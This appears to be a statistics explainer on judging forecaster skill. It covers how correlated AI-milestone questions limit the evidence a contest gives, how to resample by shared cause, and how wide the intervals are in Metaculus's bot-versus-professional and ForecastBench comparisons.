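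Forecasting skill exists, since accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, cites a growing body of research showing this and uses two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to estimate skill from past results. Superforecasters earned their name through records of this kind. Their poor results on AI suggest that this skill may not extend to judging how fast an unusual technology advances, but those results come from a single period of rapid progress.

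### When one cause decides many questions

The calculation above assumes independent questions. Now suppose that the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of *r*. Then *n* questions contain as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Questions asked | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
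| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 38 | 28 | 13 | 4.5 |
| 660 | 87 | 19 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

If the correlation between questions is 0.2, any number of them provides at most as much information as five independent questions, which is far too few to tell 70% from 60%. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes it impossible to reach the equivalent of 660 independent questions.

How much luck affects a comparison of two forecasters depends on the correlation between their score differences across milestones, not the correlation between outcomes. If one forecaster gives higher probabilities than a rival on every milestone, a year of fast progress helps that forecaster on all of them, so the differences are strongly correlated and the contest mostly tests who guessed the pace. If the forecaster is higher on half the milestones and lower on the other half, fast progress helps on the first half and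 hurts on the second. Much of the shared luck then cancels, and the scores depend more on who knew which milestones would come first.

The AI Digest survey looks closer to the first case. Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most questions were positively correlated, so people who expected high benchmark scores also tended to expect higher revenue or more risk. This consistent optimism or pessimism across questions also explains why betting on fast or slow progress can succeed in a contest.

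### Resampling by shared cause

Scorers often estimate the role of luck by *bootstrapping*. They draw questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. They then calculate the average score difference for the new set and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an interval for the true difference.

Drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent. If several share a cause, the scorer should group them and draw whole groups instead. Suppose two people forecast ten gates for each of four model releases, and the difference between their scores is the same on all ten gates for a release. The first forecaster leads by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04 on three releases and trails by 0.03 on the fourth, so the average lead is 0.03.

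| What the scorer resamples | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|
| 40 separate questions | about 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 4 model releases | −0.01 to 0.055 |

The second interval includes zero because the comparison effectively rests on four results, so the lead is less secure than the first interval suggests. With so few groups, even this wider interval is only a rough guide and may be too narrow.

Questions about AI milestones could be grouped by model release, test programme or year. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions in the 2025 survey would go in the same group, since the o3 generation settled both. If the pace of progress affects every question in a survey, the whole survey is a single group and resampling can't show how the forecasters would do at a different pace. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated the survey for 2026, which will add a second year.

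### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's contest between AI bots and professional forecasters is a general forecasting contest, but it shows how wide the margin of error can be even in a paired comparison. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. It also compares the ten best bots, as a team, with a team of ten professionals using a *head-to-head score*, a peer score with only two participants. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

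| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points, meaning that equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance 93.5% of the time. The gap and the p-value imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row.

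A gap of 0.26 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 0.3% more probability than the bots did. If a gap that small were real, detecting it with 80% power would take more than a thousand times as many questions. The summer data are also compatible with a lead of about six points for either side, or roughly 6% more probability on what happened, so they don't prove that the teams were equal.

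The same caution applies to ForecastBench, where the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters. Cassi AI's lead had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and the leads of two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15. These tests did not detect a difference, but they do not show that there is none. To show parity, an organiser would have to choose a margin within which scores count as practically equal and show that the whole interval for the difference lies inside it.

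There is also no good evidence that the bots improved between spring and summer. Their score rose by one point, with a p-value of 0.784. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is much larger, about 20 points (95% interval roughly 9 to 30). Luck is unlikely to explain a change of that size, although the questions also changed between the two seasons.
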